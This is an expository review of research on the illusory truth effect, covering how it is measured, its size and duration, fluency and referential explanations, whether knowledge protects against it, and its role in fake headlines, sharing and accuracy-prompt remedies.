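# The illusory truth effect and why repeated claims feel true

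## How the effect is measured and how large it is

The illusory truth effect, also called the truth effect or the reiteration effect, is the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than comparable new ones. It occurs with both true and false statements, and researchers have found it for trivia, rumors, product claims, opinions and news headlines, in people from five to eighty years old. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease (processing fluency) as a sign of truth. The effect matters to people who study advertising, propaganda and misinformation because repetition can make a claim more believable without adding any evidence for it.

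Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first demonstrated the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions two weeks apart, college students read 60 statements and indicated how confident they were in the truth or falsity of each one. Hasher and her coauthors chose plausible but obscure statements about politics, sports, the arts and similar subjects. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and one false statement was that the capybara (actually a rodent) is the largest of the marsupials. Twenty statements appeared in all three sessions, while the other forty on each list appeared only once. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 in the first session to 4.6 in the second and 4.7 in the third. This rise occurred for both true and false statements, while ratings of the unrepeated statements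 did not change.

### The standard experiment

Most later studies have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants encounter a set of statements, often while doing something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is or sorting them by topic. In the test phase, which may follow immediately or weeks later, they judge the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. Careful researchers pretest the statements to check that few people know whether they are true. They also rotate the sets, so that a statement that is old for one participant is new for another. Without rotation, a difference in judged truth between old and new statements could come from the statements themselves.

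The effect can be scored by comparing ratings of the same item before and after repetition, as in the rise from 4.2 to 4.7, or by comparing ratings of repeated and new items in the test phase. The before-and-after score requires a truth rating at the first encounter, and giving that rating tends to shrink the effect, perhaps because people later try to be consistent or because they have already thought about whether the statement is right. It also needs a control, like the unrepeated statements in the 1977 study, in case all ratings drift upward over time. Most studies since 2006 compare repeated with new items.

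The rating scales vary even more than the scoring. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) catalogued published and unpublished work and counted nineteen truth measures, from a true/false choice to a scale from 1 to 100. They found no study validating the assumption that these all measure the same thing.

### The average effect

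To compare results from different rating scales, researchers convert them into an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). If repeated statements average 4.5, new ones average 4.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, then *d* = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Some papers instead report *g*, which is *d* multiplied by a correction for small samples, 1 − 3 / (4(*n* − 1) − 1), where *n* is the number of participants. With 50 participants the correction is 0.985, so the two are interchangeable here.

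*The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found an effect of *d* = 0.39 with the before-and-after score and 0.53 when comparing repeated with new items. Some summaries give the second figure as 0.50. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of *g* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after correcting for small-study bias.

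Ye and colleagues left out every study that used the before-and-after score, so their figure should be compared with the old 0.53 rather than the old 0.39, which it is closer to. By that comparison, the estimate has fallen by almost a third. The correction for bias probably accounts for some of the drop. The mix of studies may account for more, since the newer pool includes experiments in which people judged truth at first exposure or saw a sign that a statement was false, both of which weaken the effect. It also includes experiments with news headlines, where the effect tends to be smaller. The average was 0.43 where participants received no sign of whether a statement was true or false.

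### Reasons for caution

Small studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished. Researchers look for the gap they leave with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average, and large ones should cluster near it. In Ye and colleagues' plot, the small studies fall mostly on the side of significant positive results, with few null results to balance them. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that relates each estimate to its imprecision, and the 0.37 is the value it predicts for a perfectly precise study. They warn that this correction becomes less accurate when studies differ greatly from one another, as these do.

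The effect varies widely between studies. The variance estimates in the same analysis imply that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. The narrow confidence interval, from 0.30 to 0.44, describes how well we know the mean, but gives little idea of what the next experiment will find. Differences in design, such as the task at exposure and the type of statement, explained about 37% of the variation between studies.

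Missing statistics are a second problem. Henderson and colleagues planned a meta-analysis but gave up when a trial run showed that many papers omitted the numbers needed to calculate an effect size. They concluded that nobody could do a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature. For 23 of their 51 studies, Dechêne and colleagues estimated missing standard deviations from the studies that reported them. Ye and colleagues had to do the same for 136 of 366 effect sizes. For 282, they also had to estimate the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new items, which the calculation requires because the same people rate both. When they reran the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible values, the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. This answers only part of the objection, because studies that report their numbers poorly may also differ in other ways.

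The same team judged that 139 of the 182 studies raised some concerns about risk of bias, mainly because the experimenters had not registered their plans in advance and so could have chosen which results to report. Effect sizes did not differ significantly between studies with and without such concerns. The team had not preregistered the meta-analysis either.

The systematic map gives another reason for caution, because 96% of its studies reported statistically significant results. Even a study with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in ten, so such a high rate suggests either experiments with very high statistical power or selective publication. The rate is similar across psychology, where Henderson and colleagues put the share of published articles that confirm their hypothesis at about 95%.

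The best reply to the worry about selective publication is *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), a Registered Report whose publication did not depend on its results. In this format, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. The study analyzed data from 567 British adults and found a clear effect, with average truth ratings of 4.51 for repeated statements and 4.13 for new ones on a seven-point scale. There is no serious doubt that the effect exists, but its exact average size is uncertain.

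### What the size means in practice

Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, report the effect in units that are easier to picture than a standardized effect size. They combined 808,231 individual answers from 12,249 people in 59 studies, so they did not have to guess at missing statistics. On rating scales converted to run from 0 to 100, repetition raised the average truth rating by about 8 points. In studies with a true/false choice, it multiplied the odds of answering "true" by 1.87. In their model, this means a typical participant calls about 51% of new statements true and about 66% of repeated ones.

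An effect of that size is enough to change many judgments when a person has no firm opinion, but far too small to turn confident disbelief into confident belief. The estimate is limited because the database contains only studies whose authors made their data available, and because in almost three quarters of its test phases people judged the statements on the same day they first saw them, on average four minutes later.

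The raw answers also show that the repetition effect varied most between people, with a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 7 between experiments and 3 between statements. The size of the effect therefore depends much more on who is reading than on which obscure fact is repeated. If individual effects follow a bell curve, an average of 8 points and a standard deviation of 10 imply that about one person in five shows no effect or a reversed one. Similarly, 85% of participants in the Registered Report rated repeated statements higher overall.

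Who are the more susceptible people? Nobody has a good answer yet. De Keersmaecker and colleagues, in a series of large samples, found no link with cognitive ability, with a preference for intuition over deliberation, or with the desire for quick and definite answers. Stump and colleagues did find links with the last two, stronger after ten minutes than after a week. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, argue that the likely culprit is measurement. An experiment can establish an average effect while measuring each individual badly. They express the reliability of an individual's score as

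ρ = γ² / (γ² + 2/*L*)

where γ is the ratio of real differences between people to the random noise in a single answer, and *L* is the number of repeated (and likewise of new) statements that each person judges. To take an invented case, if γ is 0.3, then 20 statements of each kind give a reliability of 0.47, and 60 give 0.73. Low reliability pulls any correlation with a personality trait toward zero. Recruiting more participants does not help, because it only makes researchers more certain of a correlation that is too small.

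### More repetitions and longer delays

Politicians and advertisers repeat claims many times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, had people rate how interesting trivia statements were, showing each statement up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and new ones on a six-point scale.

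| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating, experiment 1 | Average truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The largest gain came when people encountered a statement for the second time. In the second experiment, a single earlier exposure added 0.62 points, and the next 26 exposures together added 0.61. A logarithmic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Differences beyond nine exposures were not statistically significant. The 1977 ratings followed the same pattern, rising by 0.4 and then by 0.1.

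The samples were small (51 and 57 people after dropouts and exclusions), all the statements were true, and participants saw all the repetitions in a single session of about an hour. No one in these experiments appeared to be pushing a claim. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which an interviewee in a newspaper article asserted up to seven times that microcredit reduces poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which made the claim less believable. Repetition may therefore bring diminishing returns sooner than the table suggests when the speaker has an obvious motive.

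The Registered Report provides the most direct evidence on how long the effect lasts. Participants first sorted 64 statements by topic. In each of four tests at different times, they then judged 16 of those statements and 16 new ones. No statement appeared in more than one test.

| Time since exposure | Repeated | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
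| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect was still detectable after a month, at about a fifth of its initial size. Ratings of new statements barely changed, so the decline came almost entirely from lower ratings of repeated ones.

The meta-analyses show no such clear decline. Ye and colleagues found average effects of 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 for delays within a day, 0.36 for delays of up to a week and 0.25 for longer ones. Once they held other features of the studies constant, the only significant difference was that effects were smaller for delays within a day than for delays of up to a week. Dechêne and colleagues had compared repeated with new items and found almost identical effects at every delay.

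The Registered Report deserves more weight on this point. A meta-analysis mostly compares different experiments, and those with long delays may also differ from those with short ones in their tasks, statements and participants. Henderson and colleagues changed only the delay and tested the same people each time. Still, they used one design with one exposure task, and other experiments that varied the delay have had mixed results. Silva and colleagues also found a smaller effect after a week than after a few minutes, but Nadarevic and Erdfelder found none after ten minutes and a substantial one after a week. The missing effect at ten minutes might be explained if people discount a statement's familiarity when they can still recall having just read it, though the large immediate effect in the Registered Report counts against this. None of these figures covers a claim that a person keeps meeting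 month after month, where each new exposure may renew the effect.

### Whether a higher rating is a belief

All of these results come from asking people how true a statement seems. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, point out that a belief normally also affects what a person infers and does. Someone who believes that it is sunny also infers that it is daytime, and may leave the umbrella at home. If repetition merely creates a sense of familiarity, a person who has read a false statement might draw no conclusions from it. Their rating would rise only when they saw the statement again and were asked to judge it. In that case the effect would do far less harm outside the laboratory than many psychologists fear.

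One experiment used 24 pairs of statements about history. Each pair had a false premise and a second statement that the premise implied or contradicted. One premise was that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, which implies, wrongly, that the race continued through both world wars. Another was that no American astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion of 1986, which implies, wrongly, that the space shuttle Columbia did not break up over Texas in 2003. Participants saw some of the premises and later judged the second statements, which they had never seen. People who had read the premise about astronauts became less willing to accept a true statement about Columbia. Familiarity with the topic could explain higher ratings for related statements, but not this decrease.

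Ratings rose or fell as the premises implied. The evidence in the first experiment was weak, with an estimated implication effect of 0.17 on the model's scale and an interval reaching down to zero. The main planned test also found no ordinary illusory truth effect for the premises. Participants had judged the truth of the premises at exposure, so they may have tried to stay consistent. The second experiment removed that pressure by having 286 people rate only how interesting the premises were, and by testing the implied statements before the premises. The implication effect was then 0.38, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.55, and the premises showed an ordinary illusory truth effect of 0.53.

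This is good evidence that exposure can affect what people infer, at least within a single session. It does not establish that participants had come to believe the premises. Mikell and Powell acknowledge that participants may have remembered a premise but forgotten its source, or may have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to reason from it. The experiments also do not show whether the inferences would last a week.

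Evidence that repetition affects behavior is weaker. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Vellani and colleagues in which repetition made people more willing to share false headlines, but it measured stated intentions rather than actual sharing. Hassan and Barber point to a study of two Fox News programs early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One host warned viewers from the start, while the other played down the threat for weeks. Heavier viewing of the second program was associated with more cases and deaths. This study concerns behavior with real consequences, but the hosts gave their audiences different messages, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the message.

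## Why repetition feels like truth, and whether knowledge protects

People rate a statement as truer when it is repeated, even though repetition adds no evidence for it. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) distinguish two possible reasons. A person may remember encountering the statement before and take that as a reason to believe it. Or the person may not remember it but find it easy to process, and treat that ease as a sign of truth.

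### From easy reading to belief

According to the fluency account, a first reading leaves traces in memory that make the same words and ideas easier to process the next time. The reader notices this only as a vague feeling of ease. A reader who does not know whether the statement is true is then more likely to judge it true, even though the ease came from the earlier reading. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, treat the gain in ease as automatic, unlike deliberate recollection.

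There is physical evidence that repetition makes judging easier. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) attached electrodes to the faces of 75 students, who judged statements ten minutes and one week after an exposure phase. The students judged repeated statements faster and with less tension in the muscle that furrows the brow, which tenses with mental effort and unpleasant feelings. These differences and the truth effect itself were smaller after a week.

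To show that ease of reading changes judgments of truth, researchers have to vary it without repeating any statements. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, did this by varying the color of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in red or blue, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the fainter statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the clearer ones above that rate.

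*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports a small difference, *d* = 0.13, which is about a quarter of the usual repetition effect. Estimates from other experiments on legibility range from about 0.1 to above 1. The color studies therefore support the idea that ease can affect judged truth, but they do not establish how much of the repetition effect ease explains.

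People can also learn to treat ease as a sign that a statement is false. In experiments that Unkelbach published in 2007, participants judged simple statements, such as "A day has 24 hours", and received feedback. For one group, the false statements always appeared in clear print and the true ones in faint print. When this group then judged obscure statements, they called the faint ones true more often. They also came to treat new statements as more likely to be true than repeated ones. Unkelbach concluded that people normally connect ease with truth because they have learned from experience that the two go together.

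Silva and her coauthors found that this lesson did not always carry over. They gave 21 students the same reversed training with color, then tested them on statements that varied in both color and repetition. The students had learned the color rule, calling 69% of faint statements true and 62% of clear ones. Yet they also called 74% of repeated statements true and only 57% of new ones. In another experiment, 25 students trained on repetition itself, with every repeated statement false and every new one true. Afterwards they still called 62% of repeated statements true, compared with 54% of new ones. The samples are small, but the results suggest that people can tell the two sources of ease apart, and that a short training session does little to undo a lifetime of associating repetition with truth.

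Ease seems to matter mainly by comparison. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009), in *Mix me a list*, found a strong truth effect when the test phase mixed repeated and new statements, but none when it contained only repeated ones. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) explains that people notice a change in effort more than its level, as someone lifting a barbell notices if it turns out to be light plastic. In a mixed list, the new statements also feel harder than their neighbors and so less true. This would explain why the effect is larger when researchers compare repeated with new items than when they compare ratings before and after repetition.

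Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach tested whether repeated statements seem true only because people reason that a claim they keep hearing is probably true. In two preregistered experiments with 468 participants, they compared statements that people had actually met before with statements merely described as repeated. Actual repetition had the larger effect, so experiencing repetition adds to the effect beyond knowing that a statement was repeated.

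### Kahneman's cognitive ease

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized this account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), using the term cognitive ease for the feeling that thinking is going smoothly. Repetition, clear print, a recently activated idea and a good mood can all produce it. Because the feeling is much the same whatever its cause, people can mistake it for a sign of truth. In Kahneman's example, people who had repeatedly seen the phrase "the body temperature of a chicken" became more willing to accept that a chicken's temperature is 144 degrees, or any other arbitrary number. The familiar phrase made the whole claim seem familiar. The example goes back to experiments on hens' temperature and similar topics that Begg, Armour and Kerr published in 1985.

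At least one well-known study in Kahneman's chapter has failed to replicate. In it, 40 Princeton students answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Of those who read the puzzles in normal print, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read them in faint print. Kahneman took this as evidence that mental strain makes people think more carefully. In 2015 Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the study with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. This undermines the claim that hard-to-read print improves reasoning, but has little bearing on whether repetition makes statements seem true. The chapter's tip that bright blue or red text is more believable rests on Reber and Schwarz's color experiment, which found a small effect.

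### Coherence as an alternative to ease

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that people judge a statement's truth by what it connects to in memory. Someone who reads that the capybara is the largest marsupial calls up stored memories about capybaras, marsupials and size, which the theory calls references. A statement seems true when it has many references and they fit together. The first reading links the references, so they form a more coherent network at the second reading.

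This referential theory and the fluency account both predict that repetition raises truth ratings for obscure trivia, but they differ over statements that conflict with what a person already knows. Under the referential theory, repeating such a statement should do little because its references do not fit together, whereas under the fluency account repetition should still help by making the statement easier to process. The referential theory also predicts that an entirely new statement will gain credibility if it shares references with earlier ones, and Unkelbach and Rom confirmed this in one of their five experiments. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) uses the same theory to explain why the effect extends to statements that people can infer from those they have read.

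A defender of the fluency account can reply that related statements are also easier to read because they share words and ideas. This is a weaker explanation for Mikell and Powell's finding that reading a false premise made people *less* willing to accept a new statement that contradicted it. But the referential theory does not easily explain the color experiments, since bright blue letters add no references to memory.

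The two explanations may also describe parts of one process. Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments by Topolinski and colleagues in which people processed sets of three related words more easily than unrelated sets, even when they hadn't noticed that the words were related. If coherence produces ease, most experiments that vary one will also vary the other.

### When familiarity is a good guide

Psychologists often describe the truth effect as a bias, but Reber and Unkelbach argue that trusting ease is reasonable if most of the statements a person meets are true. They start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence:

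P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) P(true) / [P(fluent | true) P(true) + P(fluent | false) P(false)]

They then assume that exposure makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The right-hand side then reduces to P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has met. Suppose 90% of these are true and the person calls 60% of them true, roughly the rate for repeated statements in one experiment. The share of correct judgments is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is better than guessing. If only 40% of the statements were true, accuracy would fall to 0.48.

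This calculation proves less than it seems to, because if exposure makes true and false statements equally easy to process, ease cannot help a person tell them apart, and the result depends entirely on the share that are true. Reber and Unkelbach argue more convincingly that true statements are probably repeated more. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and countless incorrect ones, so any particular wrong figure should turn up less often than the right one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person has already met 30% of all true statements on a subject but only 10% of the false ones. If the subject has equal numbers of each, a familiar statement has a 75% chance of being true (0.3 / 0.4).

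That advantage disappears when many people repeat the same falsehood, as with a popular myth or an organized campaign. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge little direct evidence on how often familiar statements are true in daily life. People do adjust to some extent. Skurnik and colleagues found that participants who believed most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* (Corneille and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that repetition can make information seem more fake in some contexts.

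### Known falsehoods

For decades, researchers assumed that repetition affects only statements whose truth people are unsure about. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), which reports two experiments with 40 students each. They included falsehoods that contradict facts people know, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. They identified these from earlier data on what most people know and from a quiz at the end of the first experiment.

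On a six-point scale, students gave known falsehoods an average truth rating of 2.93 when repeated and 2.59 when new. Both averages are on the "false" side of the scale, so repetition made the students less sure the statements were false but did not convince them they were true. Fazio and colleagues called the failure to use a known fact *knowledge neglect*.

Their second experiment asked how this happens. Students answered "true" or "false", and the researchers fitted two models that break each answer into steps with separate probabilities:

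- *K* is the probability of retrieving the relevant fact.
- *F* is the probability of answering "true" because the statement feels easy.
- *G* is the probability of guessing "true" when neither knowledge nor ease decides the matter.

In the fluency-first model, a person searches memory only if ease has not already produced the answer "true". The probability of calling a falsehood true is then

*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

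In the knowledge-first model, ease matters only if the search of memory fails:

(1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

In the table's example, *K* is 0.72, *G* is 0.21, and repetition raises *F* from 0.35 to 0.44. Fazio and colleagues obtained these values by fitting the fluency-first model, so the values are only illustrative for the knowledge-first model.

| Probability of answering "true" | New | Repeated |
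|---|---|---|
| Falsehood, fluency-first model | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Falsehood, knowledge-first model | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| True statement, either model | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The last row has only one version because the two models give the same formula for true statements. Knowledge and ease both lead to the answer "true", so their order makes no difference. Only false statements can distinguish the models, and the predictions differ most when knowledge is strong. If *K* were 1, people would still accept a new falsehood 35% of the time and a repeated one 44% of the time under the fluency-first model, but would accept neither under the knowledge-first model.

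The fluency-first model fitted the students' answers better. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they could have retrieved the right answer. If so, prompting people to consult their own knowledge should help. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) describes research suggesting that it does.

### A challenge to the fluency-first model

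Shechter and Klauer dispute that conclusion in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, December 2025). They argue that the original comparison put the knowledge-first model at a disadvantage by assuming that people retrieve a fact equally often whether they read a true statement or a false one. But a true statement is a better reminder because it matches the stored fact more closely. When the statement is false, the reader must also notice that it conflicts with the fact.

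Shechter and Klauer therefore allowed *K* to be lower for falsehoods. They also merged baseline ease with guessing, because the original knowledge-first model could not estimate the two separately. They then fitted the refined versions of both models to seven data sets from six earlier papers, including the 2015 paper. Neither model fit better overall, so the older data did not establish whether ease or knowledge comes first.

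Shechter and Klauer ran two new experiments, with 324 people in total, to distinguish between the models. In the first, 198 online participants judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and highly implausible falsehoods. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (*d* = 0.367), followed by plausible falsehoods (0.246) and implausible ones (0.165). The knowledge-first model fitted the answers well, but the fluency-first model did not. The fluency-first model still fitted poorly when the researchers allowed repetition to increase ease of processing less for implausible falsehoods than for other statements.

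The second experiment kept the statements the same and varied how easily people could retrieve the relevant fact. Before each judgment, 126 students in Freiburg read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant sentence. For the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the hint mentioned that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Hints made the students much more accurate but did not measurably reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit better, although its predictions also differed significantly from the data (*p* = .001). Both models predict a larger repetition effect for falsehoods than for true statements, but the students showed the opposite.

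The new experiments weaken the claim that ease overrides knowledge, but they do not overturn the 2015 finding that repetition raises ratings of known falsehoods. The knowledge-first model can explain that finding, because people sometimes fail to retrieve a fact they would get right in a quiz. The 2015 quiz may have been easier than the truth judgments, since it showed the correct answer alongside the false one. The other criterion for a known falsehood was also lenient, since only 60% of people in the earlier data had to have answered correctly. On this reading, repetition influences people only when the relevant knowledge does not come to mind.

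### Absurd claims

If strong knowledge protects people, repetition should not make them more likely to believe claims that almost everyone can reject at once. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand tested such claims, including that the Earth is a perfect square, in the first study of their 2018 paper *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*. A single earlier exposure did not make these claims seem more accurate, though it did raise accuracy ratings for unfamiliar trivia.

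A year later, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook questioned whether absurd claims are exempt. They tested statements across the whole range of plausibility and concluded that repetition increases belief at every level. The effect they measured was largest for ambiguous statements, but their simulation showed that the way people report their beliefs could produce this pattern.

Suppose, for example, that belief varies along a bell curve, that people answer "true" when it passes some threshold, and that repetition always raises belief by 0.3 standard deviations. A statement that 50% of people accept would rise to about 62%, while one that 2% accept would rise only to about 4%. The second increase would be much easier to miss, even though belief changed by the same amount. This possibility also complicates the 2025 results, because a smaller effect on implausible falsehoods need not mean that knowledge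 blocked the influence of repetition.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille looked for such a small change in 2022, in *Is Earth a perfect square?* They showed people highly implausible statements five times instead of once and used a 100-point scale, which can detect slight shifts in belief. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer than new ones, but still rated them as false.

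## Repeated headlines, corrections and ways to weaken the effect

Fake news headlines are less plausible than obscure trivia but more plausible than the claim that the Earth is a perfect square. Most readers doubt them, but few can rule them out immediately. Many of these headlines also favor one political side, which gives the other side's supporters a reason to reject them. In the other two studies of their 2018 paper, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand tested whether repetition makes such headlines more believable.

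### Fake headlines in a social media format

In their second study, 949 online participants saw six real and six fake headlines laid out as Facebook posts, and said whether they would share each one. After about a minute of other questions, they rated the accuracy of these headlines and 12 new ones on a four-point scale. Fake headlines averaged 1.77 when repeated and 1.65 when new (*d* = 0.25). Both averages are well below the midpoint of 2.5, so most participants still disbelieved the fake headlines. With repetition, the number of participants who, on average, rated the fake headlines as accurate rose from 38 (4%) to 73 (8%).

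Repetition also made headlines that went against a participant's politics seem more accurate (*d* = 0.15, compared with 0.23 for congenial ones). One fake story was about a Black Lives Matter supporter who accidentally shot himself while taking a selfie to protest against Donald Trump. A single earlier exposure raised the share of Hillary Clinton's supporters who rated it accurate from 12% to 18%, and the share of Trump's supporters from 19% to 36%. Across all headlines, the effect of repetition did not differ significantly between congenial and uncongenial stories, though the difference was in the same direction in the third study.

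That study brought 566 people back after a week. Among fake headlines they had not known before the experiment, those they had seen twice averaged 1.70, those seen once 1.66, and new ones 1.60. The effect lasted, but it was small.

In both studies, half of the participants saw the fake headlines in the exposure phase with the warning Facebook used at the time, a caution symbol and the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In the second study, the label cut the share of fake headlines that people would consider sharing from 35% to 24%. It also made fake headlines seem slightly less accurate, but repetition raised their accuracy ratings about as much with the label (*d* = 0.23) as without it (0.26). A repeated headline that had carried the label was about as believable as a new, unlabeled one.

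The results of the third study are less clear. Among headlines that participants had not known beforehand, the repetition effect was 0.14 with the label and 0.25 without it, a difference that was not significant. When Pennycook and colleagues included the headlines that people already knew, as they had also planned, the effect was 0.06 with the label and 0.24 without it, a significant difference. They suggest that people may remember a warning better when they already know the story. Their conclusion that such labels are not an effective solution is stronger than these mixed results support.

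### Why the effect is smaller for headlines

Ye and colleagues found an average effect of *g* = 0.17 for headlines, compared with 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia. The estimate for headlines is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.34. The gap may exist because researchers usually choose trivia that people are unsure about, but choose headlines for their relevance to misinformation. The look of a social media post may also make readers more skeptical.

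The second explanation fits poorly with an experiment by Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*. They had 165 people read difficult trivia statements and, five minutes later, judge these and new ones shown as Instagram posts. Repetition multiplied the odds of answering "true" by about 7, compared with an average of 1.87 in Lesche and Stump's database. Visible like counts did not change the repetition effect, although people were less likely to believe posts with few likes than posts with many. The experiment shows that a social media format at the time of judgment need not weaken the effect. It does not establish how people absorb claims while scrolling through a feed, because they first read the statements in plain text.

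The first explanation has better support. Béna and colleagues had found that repetition affected trivia about four times as much as conspiracy theories, but participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) repeated the study as a Registered Report with 296 American adults. They paired each conspiracy theory with a false trivia statement that people had rated equally plausible. For example, they matched the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land.

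On a six-point scale, repetition raised ratings of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 (*d* = 0.18) and ratings of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95 (*d* = 0.26). The planned test found no significant difference between the two increases (*p* = .061), but an unplanned analysis of individual answers found a small one (*p* = .044), so some difference may remain after matching. The effect for these implausible trivia statements was well below the usual average for trivia, which suggests that much of the gap between headlines and trivia comes from plausibility. Repetition did not have a measurably larger effect on people who were generally more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

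Most of this research comes from Europe and North America, but *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* surveyed 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, using headlines about COVID-19. Repetition raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 4.4% in India and 7.0% in the Philippines.

### From belief to sharing

If people prefer to share what they think is true, repetition should make them more willing to share. Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*. In one experiment, 160 people read health claims and then rated, from 1 to 100, how much they wanted to pass each one on to other participants. False claims averaged 27.8 when repeated and 25.8 when new. In a second experiment, 100 people chose general knowledge statements for an imaginary Twitter account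 and again favored repeated ones.

The increase of two points out of 100 is small compared with the gap of about 26 points between people's willingness to share true and false health claims. In a statistical analysis, perceived accuracy accounted for the whole increase. That fits the proposed explanation, but the researchers measured perceived accuracy without varying it independently, so something else could have raised both ratings. Vellani and colleagues also note that experiments with political claims have had mixed results, perhaps because partisan loyalty influences sharing more than repetition does.

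Repetition may encourage people to share headlines they don't believe. Effron and Raj showed people headlines labeled as false, up to four times each. According to the survey *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, participants came to see sharing the repeated headlines as less unethical, even when they did not believe them.

Other intentions seem harder to change. In an experiment from *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who saw them once (*d* = 0.33), but their intention to get vaccinated did not change.

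### Judging truth at first reading

The most promising remedy readers can apply themselves is to ask whether a claim is true when they first encounter it. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the average effect was 0.10, not significantly different from zero, when participants judged truth during the exposure phase. It was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they only read or listened.

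*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) examined which claims this protects against. Participants first rated a set of statements for either interest or truth, and later rated the truth of those statements and new ones. In the last two experiments, with 68 and 89 students, a final quiz tested which facts each person knew. The table gives the average rating of repeated falsehoods minus that of new ones, on a six-point scale.

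| First task | Type of falsehood | Tested immediately | Tested after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | Contradicts a known fact | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Rate interest | Contradicts an unknown fact | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Rate truth | Contradicts a known fact | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Rate truth | Contradicts an unknown fact | +0.15 | +0.17 |

When students judged whether a claim was true the first time they read it, repetition no longer made falsehoods seem truer, provided the students knew the correct facts. This protection lasted two days, the longest delay tested. The early judgment didn't help when students did not know the facts. Brashier and colleagues conclude that it leads people to retrieve knowledge they would otherwise neglect, which would explain why it didn't help students who lacked that knowledge.

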